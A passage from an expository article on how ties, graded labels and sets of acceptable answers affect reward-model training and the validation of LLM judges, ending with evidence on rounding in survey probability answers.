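| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 2.74 | 1.67 |

Both columns preserve the order but not the size of the differences. Dropping ties makes the differences too large, while forcing raters to break ties at random makes them too small, as Liu, Ge and Zhu proved. Dropping a tie treats it as compatible with any gap, but raters give that label only when their judgement is between −1 and 1.

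The stretch is fairly even in this range, from 1.45 times at a difference of 0.5 to 1.37 times at a difference of 2. A developer could undo most of it by retuning the penalty weight $\beta$ in reinforcement learning. Retuning stops working if raters declare ties more readily on some prompts than on others. On prompts where the thresholds are at 2 and −2, a true difference of 1 becomes 1.74. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model hardest on the prompts where raters were most reluctant to choose.

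Dropping ties can also be harmless. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor (2026)*, which scores paintings from expert comparisons, uses Davidson's tie model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + \nu e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}},$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The formula for B has the same denominator, so the odds of A against B among the named winners are $e^{r_A - r_B}$, exactly as in Bradley-Terry. This is equivalent to saying that each rater has a favourite and that, within a given pair, supporters of A and B are equally likely to call a tie. The ties then satisfy CAR given the pair, and an analyst can ignore them.

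Tie rates can help distinguish Davidson's model from the ordered logit, but this check requires keeping the ties in the data. Suppose both models predict 46% ties when the two responses are equally good. For pairs where one response wins 94% of the comparisons that aren't ties, Davidson's model predicts 29% ties and the ordered logit predicts 22%.

The tie parameter also matters. The painting study estimates $\nu$ from the comparisons, while pulling the scores towards the experts' ratings on a five-point scale. *Reward Lightning (2026)*, which trains a reward model for generated video, fixes its tie parameter at 5. In the 1967 model, this implies that raters call two equally good videos a tie 67% of the time. If they did so only half the time, a true difference of 1 would be estimated as 1.37. The right value probably depends on who is labelling. When Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models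 to mark ties in the same dataset of over 160,000 pairs, one found 847 and the other 3,553.

### Labels that are right on average

Liu, Pan and colleagues avoid modelling ties by assuming that labels are correct on average. They turn each label into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "B is better". Their assumption, marginal unbiasedness, is that for every prompt and pair of responses,

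$$E[Z] = P(A \text{ preferred to } B),$$

where the right side is the share of the population that prefers A. If that share is 80%, for example, raters might answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, because $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. They might also answer "better" 80% of the time and "worse" 20% of the time. The assumption restricts only the average.

Training uses the soft-label loss with $p = Z$. With enough data, the fitted difference in the example is the correct Bradley-Terry difference, $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. Dropping the "same" labels would leave only votes for A, and the fitted difference would grow without limit.

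The argument for the assumption is the wisdom of crowds. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true figure. But those people could guess any number of pounds, while a rater with three options has to round. In the ordered logit example, this rounding lowers the average. With a true difference of 1, 73% of raters would prefer A if they had no tie option, but when ties are allowed the average label is only 0.69. Giving a tie half credit has the same effect on average as settling it with a coin flip, so the fitted difference is again 0.80.

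Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest helping raters by defining the grades numerically in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the number 0.75 a meaning, but it also changes the task, because raters have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

If labels are unbiased, finer ones should make learning easier. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove this for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. The calculation gives each training example's loss a random sign and finds the largest total any model in the family can reach. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. Under their theorem, complexity can't rise when a finer label replaces a coarser one, provided the finer label is the average of the coarser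 one. For example, "same" is the average of a coin flip between "better" and "worse".

The proof works because the largest total is a convex function of the labels. Coarsening adds noise around the finer label, which can raise the average of a convex function but not lower it. The complexity of unbiased labels therefore lies between that of exact population shares, which is the lowest, and that of forced choices, which is the highest.

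The benefit is less noise, since all unbiased labels lead to the same reward with unlimited data. If 80% prefer A, a forced choice has a variance of 0.16, and the three-level label in the example has a variance of 0.06. A developer would therefore need about 2.7 times as many forced choices as three-level labels to estimate the share with the same precision.

### Two experiments with synthetic raters

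Liu, Pan and colleagues tested this with labels from a large reward model instead of people. For each pair in a public dataset of 77,016 comparisons, they converted the difference between the large model's scores into a probability. They then rounded this probability at random, up or down to the next allowed value, with odds that kept the label equal to the original probability on average. They used three sets of allowed values: {0, 1}, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1}. They trained two small models on each kind of label and averaged the results over five runs.

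| Labels | Llama 1B, similar data | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, similar data | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On held-out data from the same source, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On RewardBench, adding one middle option improved accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points for both models, and further levels added less. This is good evidence that finer labels help when they are unbiased. It doesn't show whether human labels are unbiased, because the rounding procedure guaranteed that the labels in these experiments were.

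The second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The Llama model scored 76.6% on RewardBench without ties and between 75.5% and 77.5% when 25% to 75% of the pairs were ties. Gemma scored 83.2% without ties and between 82.4% and 84.9% with them. The share of ties therefore had little effect on ranking accuracy.

Ties greatly improved the predicted probabilities. Cross-entropy loss penalises inaccurate probabilities, and a model that always answers 50% gets 0.69. Llama's loss was 1.04 without ties and 0.33 to 0.53 when a quarter to three-quarters of the pairs were ties. Gemma's loss was 6.48 without ties and 0.58 to 0.61 with them. Gemma without ties ranked 94% of held-out pairs correctly, but its probabilities were far worse than if it had always answered 50%.

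This is probably because the large model always gave the dataset's chosen response a probability of at least 50%, so rounding to three levels could produce only the labels "same" and "better". With the ties removed, no label contradicted another, and nothing stopped the reward differences from growing. Training on ties alone failed in the opposite way, with both models ending at a loss of 0.69 and ranking no better than chance.

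### Being unbiased and being coarsened at random

Marginal unbiasedness and CAR are both meant to let an analyst use coarse labels without modelling the raters in detail, but neither implies the other. Suppose each rater privately estimates the share of people who would prefer A, and can report "better", "same" or "worse". The numbers in brackets are average labels.

| Rater's exact estimate | Fixed buckets, with limits at 0.25 and 0.75 | Random rounding |
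|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Always "same" (0.5) | "Same" 80%, "better" 20% (0.6) |
| 0.8 | Always "better" (1) | "Same" 40%, "better" 60% (0.8) |

Fixed buckets satisfy CAR, but the soft-label loss still gives biased estimates here. It would fit a reward difference of 0 in the first row, where the correct value is 0.41, and an infinite difference in the second, where the correct value is 1.39. An analyst who knows the bucket boundaries should use the likelihood of each interval instead of averaging the labels.

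Random rounding is unbiased, but it violates CAR because a rater whose estimate is 0.6 is twice as likely to answer "same" as one whose estimate is 0.8. If the two estimates are equally common, a rater who answers "same" has a 67% chance of having the 0.6 estimate, whereas taking the label at face value gives 50%. Averaging the labels works well in this case, but treating them as sets does not.

Exact labels satisfy both conditions. For coarse labels, the developer has to know whether raters use fixed buckets or round at random. People who follow the instruction "choose 'same' if the gap is small" seem closer to using fixed buckets, so the soft-label loss would be the wrong choice for them.

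### Learning the thresholds

Liu, Pan and colleagues reject the 1967 tie model partly because it has a parameter to tune, and would need more for finer scales. Afsharrad and colleagues answer this by learning the parameters along with the rewards. They use seven labels, from "B is much better" to "A is much better", separated by six thresholds. The probability of a label whose interval runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ is

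$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - \Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is now $r_A - r_B$. The outermost intervals extend to infinity. If the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and A leads by 1, the model predicts 24% "slightly better", 26% "better", 12% "much better", 20% "about the same" and 18% for the three grades that favour B. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of each observed label.

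This is the ordered logit model with more thresholds. Its labels are fixed buckets, so they satisfy CAR as long as all raters share the same thresholds.

Afsharrad and colleagues tried three versions. The symmetric version mirrors the thresholds around zero, so that "slightly better" covers the same range of reward gaps whichever response is preferred. The asymmetric version learns all six thresholds separately. The third version, the all-threshold loss, has no probability model and instead sums a penalty for each threshold that the reward gap is on the wrong side of.

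All three need something to fix the scale. Suppose every training pair has a reward difference inside the interval for its label. Doubling all the rewards and thresholds moves each difference further from the edges of its interval, which raises the predicted probability of each pair's label. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to zero without reaching a minimum. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. The thresholds grew throughout training without this penalty but settled with $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1.

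The penalty keeps training stable, but it also makes the size of the learned differences depend partly on $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with the raters. Disagreement between raters could set the scale instead. If three raters give the same pair different labels, no reward difference fits all of them, and the loss from the misfit grows as the rewards do. HelpSteer2 mostly lacks information about this disagreement because Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the result.

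The averaging also means that the middle label, "about the same", records disagreement between raters in these experiments. Raters could not declare a tie, and the team removed pairs whose three grades spanned more than two levels, so a zero can arise only when some raters call A slightly better and others call B slightly better. Wang and colleagues left these pairs out of training. Afsharrad and colleagues evidently kept them, since they used 9,125 pairs, and removing the 22% with a zero gives the 7,118 that Wang and colleagues report.

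### Results on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. They tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences and style. The table compares the symmetric ordered logit with the best of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in each case.

| Training data and base model | RewardBench: ordered logit | RewardBench: best older loss | RM-Bench: ordered logit | RM-Bench: best older loss |
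|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | **84.3** | 80.2 (margin) | 65.1 | **65.7** (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | **80.0** (scaled) | **64.7** | 63.0 (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | **80.7** (soft label) | **63.7** | 62.7 (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | **80.7** | 80.5 (soft label) | **67.6** | 67.3 (scaled) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | **75.6** (scaled) | 60.1 | **62.0** (margin) |
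| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | **76.4** | 73.0 (scaled) | **61.5** | 60.9 (margin) |

The symmetric ordered logit scored highest of the six methods in seven of the twelve comparisons. Older losses scored highest in four, and the all-threshold loss scored highest in one, with 65.8 for Llama on RM-Bench.

Comparing the ordered logit with the best of the three older losses is a harsh test, since a developer doesn't know beforehand which of the three will do well. Averaged over all twelve comparisons, the ordered logit scored 71.1, the scaled loss 69.4, the margin loss 69.1 and soft labels 66.8. The ordered logit's lead is a real advantage if it holds up, but each figure comes from a single training run, so it's hard to tell how much of the lead is luck.

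In a separate test in the same paper, Afsharrad and colleagues moved some or all of the HelpSteer2 labels up or down by one level before training Llama. The RewardBench score was 84.3 with clean labels, 80.8 with 75% of them moved and 84.6 with all of them moved. Moving more labels is unlikely to have helped, so differences of almost four points may be ordinary variation between runs, and most of the gaps in the table are smaller than that.

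### Evidence about the size of preferences

Benchmark accuracy measures only whether a reward model scores the better response higher, not by how much. The accuracies in the table could therefore improve without the model getting any better at estimating the size of the differences. Afsharrad and colleagues report three further results that seem to bear on size.

The most relevant result is how well the model predicts the grade itself. The main text reports about 55% exact accuracy and 85% within one level for Llama on HelpSteer3 validation data. On the 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, exact accuracy was 29.7%, and 72.5% of predictions were within one level. On the HelpSteer2 training pairs, the figures were 60.2% and 95.7%, so much of the apparent precision didn't carry over to new pairs.

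Afsharrad and colleagues also trained models with the older losses and fitted thresholds to them afterwards. The best of these reached 16.1% exact accuracy and 48.7% within one level on the held-out pairs. They present this as evidence for learning rewards and thresholds together, but the baselines are weak. In HelpSteer2 as a whole, 22% of labels are zero ("about the same") and another 33% are one level away. If the held-out pairs are similar, always answering "about the same" would score about 22% and 55%, beating all the baselines. A likely reason is that the team fitted the thresholds to reward differences on the training pairs, and a model that has partly memorised those pairs will exaggerate the differences. Fitting the thresholds on separate data would make the comparison fairer.

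The ordered logit beats the constant answer by about 8 points on exact accuracy and 17 points on accuracy within one level, so it has learned something about the strength of preferences. But even perfect grade predictions wouldn't determine the spacing of the rewards, because stretching the rewards and thresholds together wouldn't change any prediction.

When a Llama model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.827 higher on average, compared with 0.501 for the ordered logit model. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this 87% fall as a sign that the remaining errors are close calls. But the ordered logit's penalty on its thresholds also keeps rewards small, and the ordinary model had no such penalty. Dividing all of the ordinary model's rewards by 7.6 would produce the same fall without changing any rankings. The largest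 error also fell by a factor of 8, from about 20 to 2.5, as we'd expect if most of the change were in scale. A better measure would divide the average margin on wrongly ranked pairs by the average margin on correctly ranked ones. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

The paper also calls its models robust to raters who misjudge the strength of their preferences, based on the test that shifted labels by one level. Each affected label was equally likely to move up or down, regardless of the responses, so the errors largely cancel out. The test doesn't cover vagueness that depends on the judgement, such as the reluctance to commit to short answers described earlier. That kind of vagueness biases an ordered logit too. If the thresholds are 1 and −1, two answers are equally good, and a third of the raters who would pick the short one say "about the same" instead,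 the model puts the long answer ahead by 0.21, even with the correct thresholds.

Replacing labels with random grades, also without regard to the raters' judgements, did more damage. RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3 to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels replaced, to 75.7 with half and to 53.2 with all of them.

In later work, the reward model itself outputs grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences (2026)* trains a model to give each response a probability distribution over a fixed list of scores, and to make the chosen response likely to score higher than the rejected one. The paper shows that this objective keeps pushing chosen responses towards the top score and rejected ones towards the bottom. To tie the scores to actual quality, a second version adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad". The extra labels changed the average over four benchmarks by between −0.3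 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. All four benchmarks measure how responses are ordered, so they could easily miss an improvement in the scores themselves.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose the Pearson distance correlation to measure how well a model recovers the relative sizes of reward differences. Across many pairs of responses, it correlates the absolute difference between their true rewards with the absolute difference between their predicted rewards. It is 1 if the model gets all the relative sizes right, even if it ranks some pairs the wrong way round. Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't affect it. For the three differences in the dropped-ties table, it would exceed 0.999, since the stretch there is almost even. It would be lower if the stretch varied from prompt to prompt.

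Kaufmann and colleagues' method learns the strength of a preference from response times, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is strong. It compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, because some people are faster than others. In simulations with known rewards, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Real preference datasets don't include true rewards, so they can calculate the correlation exactly only in simulations.

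## Studies that ask raters for every acceptable answer

With grades and ties, a rater still gives one verdict on a pair of responses. A developer could instead ask the rater to mark every answer that seems acceptable. If the rater marks both, the developer has to decide whether the rater favors one of them but didn't say which, or whether accepting both is the rater's full judgement.

### Two readings of "both responses are fine"

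Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, call these epistemic and ontic sets. An epistemic set describes incomplete knowledge of a single value. For example, someone who roughly knows a president's birth date might give an interval in which exactly one date is right. An ontic set is a complete description of something with several parts, such as the languages a person speaks, and all of its members are correct.

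The two readings lead to different statistics. In the earlier example with 30 answers of "A", 10 of "B" and 60 of "either", exactly 90% of raters accept A on the ontic reading. On the epistemic reading, anywhere from 30% to 90% of raters could have A as their favourite, and the analyst needs a further assumption, such as coarsening at random (CAR), to narrow the range.

Coarsening at random (CAR) applies only to the epistemic reading, in which each set contains one hidden answer. The results on ambiguity degree also assume this. If the set is instead the rater's exact judgement, the rater has coarsened nothing, so there is no coarsening mechanism to ignore.

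Couso and Dubois show that the result of conditioning also depends on the reading. Suppose raters judge three responses, and 30 report "A", 30 report "B" and 40 report "A or C". An analyst wants to set C aside. On the ontic reading, 60 raters don't accept C, and half of them accept A. On the epistemic reading, the raters whose favourite isn't C are those 60 plus however many of the other 40 favour A, so A's share is between 50% and 70%. But Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, found that the two readings give exactly the same results when analysts test interval-valued data for stochastic dominance.

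The main argument that raters have a hidden favourite is that they often name one when pressed. The HelpSteer2 raters often named a favourite between responses with equal grades, although their length rule for ties may explain part of this. Raters may also say "both are fine" because it is the quickest answer.

The argument for the ontic reading is that some questions have no single answer underlying the rater's coarse response. A rater who doesn't know whether a joke is meant for friends or strangers can defend calling it either harmless or toxic. Survey statisticians use both readings. At the 2015 conference of SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probabilities, Julia Plass and coauthors presented one paper that treated coarse categorical answers as epistemic and another that treated undecided respondents' answers as ontic.

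Couso and Dubois note that an epistemic set is likely to change as more information comes in. One test is therefore to give raters who marked both responses more time. If they then settle on one, they probably had a favourite. Giving them more instructions would not be a fair test, because telling them, for example, that the audience is strangers changes the question.

The wording of the task also affects what a rater's answer means. In their prompt for response sets, Guerdan and colleagues ask for "ALL options that could reasonably apply", which is an ontic set. A button marked "either is fine" is ambiguous, since choosing it could mean that both responses are acceptable or that the rater can't tell which is better. A rater can also accept both responses and still prefer one, so a question about which responses are acceptable and a question about which is better can have different correct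 answers.

### How a set becomes a single choice

On the ontic reading, the loss of information happens when a form forces a rater who accepts several options to name one. Guerdan and colleagues model this with a matrix $F$, which has a row for each option and a column for each response set. Each entry is the probability that a rater with that set picks that option when forced. For a yes-or-no question, let $p_Y$, $p_N$ and $p_{YN}$ be the shares of raters who accept only "yes", only "no" and both, and let $\phi$ be the probability that a rater who accepts both says "yes". Then

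$$
\begin{pmatrix} \text{forced "yes"} \\ \text{forced "no"} \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \phi \\ 0 & 1 & 1-\phi \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} p_Y \\ p_N \\ p_{YN} \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Suppose 60% of raters say "yes", and raters who accept both choose at random, so $\phi = 1/2$. Very different populations would produce this result:

| Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Forced "yes" | Accept "yes" at all | Accept "no" at all |
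|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 100% | 80% |

Suppose "yes" means that a comment is toxic, and a filter removes comments that at least 70% of people could reasonably call toxic. The filter would keep the comment in the first population and remove it in the other two. Collecting more forced choices would not help, even though the analyst in this example knows $\phi$.

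Guerdan and colleagues prove in general that, if raters make no errors, forced choices determine the shares of the response sets if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it has an option for every set. In the proof, each option gives one equation and each set is one unknown, so $F$ needs as many independent columns as there are sets. The column for "accept both" is always a mixture of the columns for "only yes" and "only no", so it is not independent of them.

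A rater who accepts both options could give either a forced "yes" or a forced "no", so the two labels overlap. By Grünwald and Halpern's result on overlapping labels, CAR fails whenever some raters accept both options and others accept only one.

Developers can easily fully specify a yes-or-no question by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. A comparison of two responses needs a tie option with the same instruction. Longer scales are harder, because five grades have 31 possible response sets. Guerdan and colleagues faced this problem with summaries graded from 1 to 5, and they had only eight ratings per summary, so they merged the grades into two categories.

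Their full model also allows for mistakes. It distinguishes the set that a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully from the set that the rater actually reports, and a second matrix, $E$, gives the probability of each reported set given each careful one. If $p^*$ lists the shares of the careful sets and $o$ the shares of the forced choices, the decomposition theorem states that

$$o = F E\, p^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad p^* = E' F' o.$$

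Suppose a quarter of the raters in the table's bottom row who would accept both answers overlook "no" and report only "yes". The reported sets become 40% "only yes" and 60% "both", and the forced "yes" share rises from 60% to 70%.

The matrices $E'$ and $F'$ map in the opposite direction. $F'$ gives the probability of each set given the option that a rater picked. Recovering the sets with the second equation requires $F'$, which can't be worked out from $F$ alone. All three rows of the table have the same $F$, but the share of "yes" voters who also accept "no" is 0% in the top row and 67% in the bottom one. To learn $F'$, a developer has to ask some raters for both a forced choice and a set.

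The theorem assumes that raters with the same set of acceptable answers choose among them in the same way and make errors at the same rates. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may violate this assumption. The equations would still hold for the raters who supplied the data, because choice and error rates can be averaged across them. But the assumption matters when a developer measures $F'$ on one group of raters and applies it to another.

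### Simulated judges

This work addresses the practical problem of choosing an AI judge, a language model that rates other systems' outputs in place of people. Developers usually pick the judge that agrees best with people's forced choices. This can mislead them when people and judges choose differently between answers they all accept. Suppose people and the judge all accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" for a comment. If people choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one and the judge chooses "toxic", they appear to disagree completely.

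A judge can also match people's forced choices perfectly by accident, even though it differs from them on which options are acceptable. In one example from Guerdan and colleagues, 40% of people accept only the first option, 50% accept only the second, and 10% accept both but pick the second when forced to choose. The judge accepts only the second option 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time it accepts both but picks the first when forced. The forced choices are therefore 40% first and 60% second for both people and the judge. But 50% of people accept the first option and 60% accept the second, while the judge accepts the first 40% of the time and the second every time.

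To see how often this matters, Guerdan and colleagues simulated both the human and the judge ratings. For each of 100 items, they drew a random distribution of human response sets. They created 50 judges by adding varying amounts of noise to those distributions. When forced to choose, the simulated people and judges could lean towards the option of interest (such as "toxic"), lean against it or pick at random.

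All the agreement measures selected good judges when the task was fully specified or when people and judges leaned the same way. When they leaned in different directions, measures based on response sets still selected good judges, but measures based on the most common forced choice selected poor ones and ranked judges in an order that correlated only weakly with their performance. On a fully specified task, one rating per item selected judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item on an underspecified task.

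Rater errors had less effect on which judge ranked highest. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this result depends on the design, in which the judges' deviations were unrelated to the raters' errors. A judge that tended to make the same errors as the raters, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar ratings, would look better than it is. Errors that favoured one answer did distort estimates of how common a property was.

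### Toxicity and ten other tasks

The published version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks covering toxicity, factual accuracy, relevance and similar properties. Standard validation with forced choices selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The first version, which covered only toxicity and five models, reported a loss of 34%.

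These figures combine real ratings with assumed ones:

| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| People's forced choices | Real ratings in existing datasets |
| People's response sets | Assumed, using a sensitivity parameter |
| Judges' forced choices and response sets | Real outputs, sampled ten times per item for each kind of prompt |

The toxicity task used online comments from a public dataset called Civil Comments, and the team deliberately sampled comments on which raters disagreed. Raters had called each comment very toxic, toxic or not toxic, but nobody had asked them which other answers they would accept. The sensitivity parameter, $s$, fills this gap. It is the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If a share $o$ of raters chose one of the toxic options, the share who would accept one is

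$$o + s(1 - o).$$

For a comment that 35% of raters called toxic, this is 35% when $s = 0$ and 54.5% when $s = 0.3$. A filter with a 50% threshold would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

Nobody knows the right value of $s$ for people, so Guerdan and colleagues varied it across the range they measured in the judges, for which they had both kinds of rating. In a preprint version with eight models, the judges' estimated values of $s$ for the fluency of summaries ran from 0.10 to 0.53. In that version, GPT-3.5 Turbo best matched people's forced ratings of fluency, but using it instead of the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. This happened even with $s$ set to 0 for people, because the judges' forced choices still didn't show every answer that the judges found acceptable.

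The experiments show convincingly that judges resolve ambiguity in different ways and that this can change which judge a developer selects, but they are much weaker evidence about people. Within each task, $s$ is the same for every item, so the assumed human response sets contain no information about which items people find ambiguous. The assumption only moves the threshold. With $s = 0.3$, for example, removing comments that 50% of people would accept as toxic is the same as removing comments that 29% called toxic when forced to choose one answer. Real response sets would probably show a high $s$ for ambiguous jokes and an $s$ near 0 for plain statements of fact, which could reorder the comments.

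The same limitation affects a method that Guerdan and colleagues propose for existing datasets, which needs fewer response-set ratings. The developer collects both a forced choice and a response set for each item in a small sample, estimates $F'$ from the pairs, and uses it to reconstruct the response sets for the remaining items. In the experiments, the method selected judges almost as good as those selected with $F'$ fully known. But the datasets had no human response sets, so the paired ratings were generated from the assumed value of $s$. The method also assumes that $F'$ is the same for every item, which was true by construction in these experiments.

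Guerdan's code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* suggests that about 100 paired ratings are enough. If 65 of the 100 raters chose "not toxic" and the true $s$ is 0.3, the estimate of $s$ has a standard error of about 0.06, which is adequate for one overall figure but not for a separate figure for each kind of comment.

For developers who can't collect any sets, the preprint recommends comparing the full distributions of forced choices using KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. This did nearly as well as comparing sets until $s$ reached 0.2 or 0.3. The repository recommends a related measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the best fallback seems less settled than the advice to collect sets.

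It's also unclear how much extra work response sets are for raters. According to the repository, marking every acceptable answer may be easier than struggling to pick one when there are two or three options, but slower when there are many.

### From validating judges to training reward models

The identifiability theorem applies directly to preference data. If raters have to choose between responses A and B, we can't tell from their choices how many would have accepted both. If A replaces "yes" in the earlier table, Bradley-Terry gives A the same lead, 0.41, in the first and last rows.

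The way raters break ties also affects the learned reward. Suppose 20% of raters accept only response A, 20% accept only response B, and 60% accept both. A is longer, and raters who accept both pick the longer response 80% of the time. A then gets 68% of the votes, so a Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 0.75 higher than B's, even though 80% of raters accept each response.

The 0.75 is correct if the 60% have hidden preferences and most of them prefer the longer answer. If they were only obeying an instruction to pick one, the developer has trained the model to be long-winded. A reward based on acceptance would score the two responses equally, but it would not train the model to improve an answer that everyone already accepts.

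Reward models have to represent each response with one number, so a developer can't replace forced choices with sets of acceptable answers and keep the usual loss. Preference datasets also tend to have less information per item. Some of Guerdan and colleagues' tasks had 100 human ratings per item, whereas Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Binary* that conventional preference data have a single rater's choice for each pair.

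Padmakumar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that having multiple acceptable answers makes reward models less accurate. They took 150 pairs of responses from six datasets and had three annotators decide whether each prompt had one correct answer or several. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A reward model popular at the time correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for the 44 prompts with one correct answer, but only 0.57 for the 106 prompts with several. Its average error was 16 percentage points in the first group and 26 in the second.

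They then retrained the model with a margin that was larger when ten simulated votes from a language model agreed. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers, a small gain on a test of this size, and stayed at 0.80 for the other prompts.

The annotators in this study predicted how opinion would split, rather than reporting the set of answers they accept. One of the paper's examples offers "fall" and "summer" as the best season of the year, and another offers "fall" and "autumn". Ten people might split five to five on both pairs, but in the first case they may have different favourites, while in the second everyone should accept both answers. Response sets could distinguish these cases, unlike a forecast of the split.

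Neither study collected response sets from people or trained a reward model on them, and there appears to be little evidence from raters who report full sets of acceptable AI responses. It therefore remains untested whether training on response sets would produce better language models, or how much $F'$ varies with the prompt and response length.

One experiment could address both this and the question of hidden favourites. Raters would mark every acceptable response, then make a forced choice between the same responses on two later occasions, with the order shuffled. Among raters who accept both responses, half should switch if they choose at random, but few should switch if they have a stable favourite. The repeated choices would also provide information that single forced choices lack. In the earlier example, nobody in the first population would switch, compared with 40% of the last. The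 two occasions would have to be far enough apart for raters to forget their first choice. Even then, a fixed habit of picking the longer response could be mistaken for a preference.

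## Observed rounding and hedging by survey respondents and raters

Large collections of answers show when people become vague. Vagueness that varies with the prompt or the responses does not harm a reward model that takes them as input, but vagueness that varies between raters might. Coarsening at random (CAR) is violated if the chance of reporting a given set of judgements depends on which exact judgement in that set the rater holds.

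### Rounded percentages

Surveys measure rounding best because they ask each person many questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The Health and Retirement Study (HRS) interviews older Americans every two years and asks for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or leaving an inheritance. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the 2006 answers. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the analysis to seven waves, from 2002 to 2014. The table sorts the 17,191 respondents of 2006 by the finest answer they gave to any question.

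| Finest answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No answers at all | 2.5% |
| Only 0 or 100 | 1.9% |
| Only 0, 50 or 100 | 2.3% |
| Another multiple of 10 | 26.3% |
| Another multiple of 5 | 51.3% |
| A number from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99 | 11.7% |
| Any other number | 3.9% |

The questionnaire had up to 38 of these questions, and 82% of respondents answered using only multiples of five.

People round less near the ends of the scale. About half of the respondents gave finer answers there than in the centre, and only about 5% did the opposite. On the question about living to 75, about 4% of the answers from 1 to 24 and from 76 to 99 were not multiples of five. The share was about 0.3% for answers from 26 to 74, although each group contains 40 numbers that are not multiples of five. Respondents presumably think it is worth distinguishing 1% from 3%, but not 51% from 53%.

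Rounding therefore depends on the exact judgement, but this pattern alone doesn't violate CAR. Someone who always rounds to single points near the ends of the scale and to tens in the middle has an uneven grid, but it still divides the scale into blocks that don't overlap. The problem is the same as with the unrecorded rounding described earlier, because the analyst doesn't know each person's grid. One person's 50 covers 45 to 55, another's covers 25 to 75, and a third person means exactly 50.

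Vagueness in the HRS also varies with the question. About 4% of respondents gave no answer when asked about living to 75, compared with 31% when asked whether mutual funds would beat the cost of living by 8% over ten years. Rounding also varies with the setting. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, more people rounded at least once in live video interviews than in a web survey. Analysts can allow for both kinds of variation because the question and the setting are recorded.

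Differences in rounding between people are harder to handle. Giustinelli and colleagues found that respondents with more education or higher cognitive scores rounded less, and that those over 80 rounded more than those in their fifties. If these two age groups also have different expectations, CAR can fail in the pooled data even if it holds for each person.

Rounding is partly a stable habit. Between 2004 and 2006, 42% of respondents stayed in the same row of a table like the one above, and 80% stayed in the same row or moved to a neighbouring one. Giustinelli and colleagues call this stability remarkable, although chance alone would produce about 30% and 71%, because most people fall into two neighbouring rows. However, the measure can understate stability, because a single unusually precise answer moves a person to another row.

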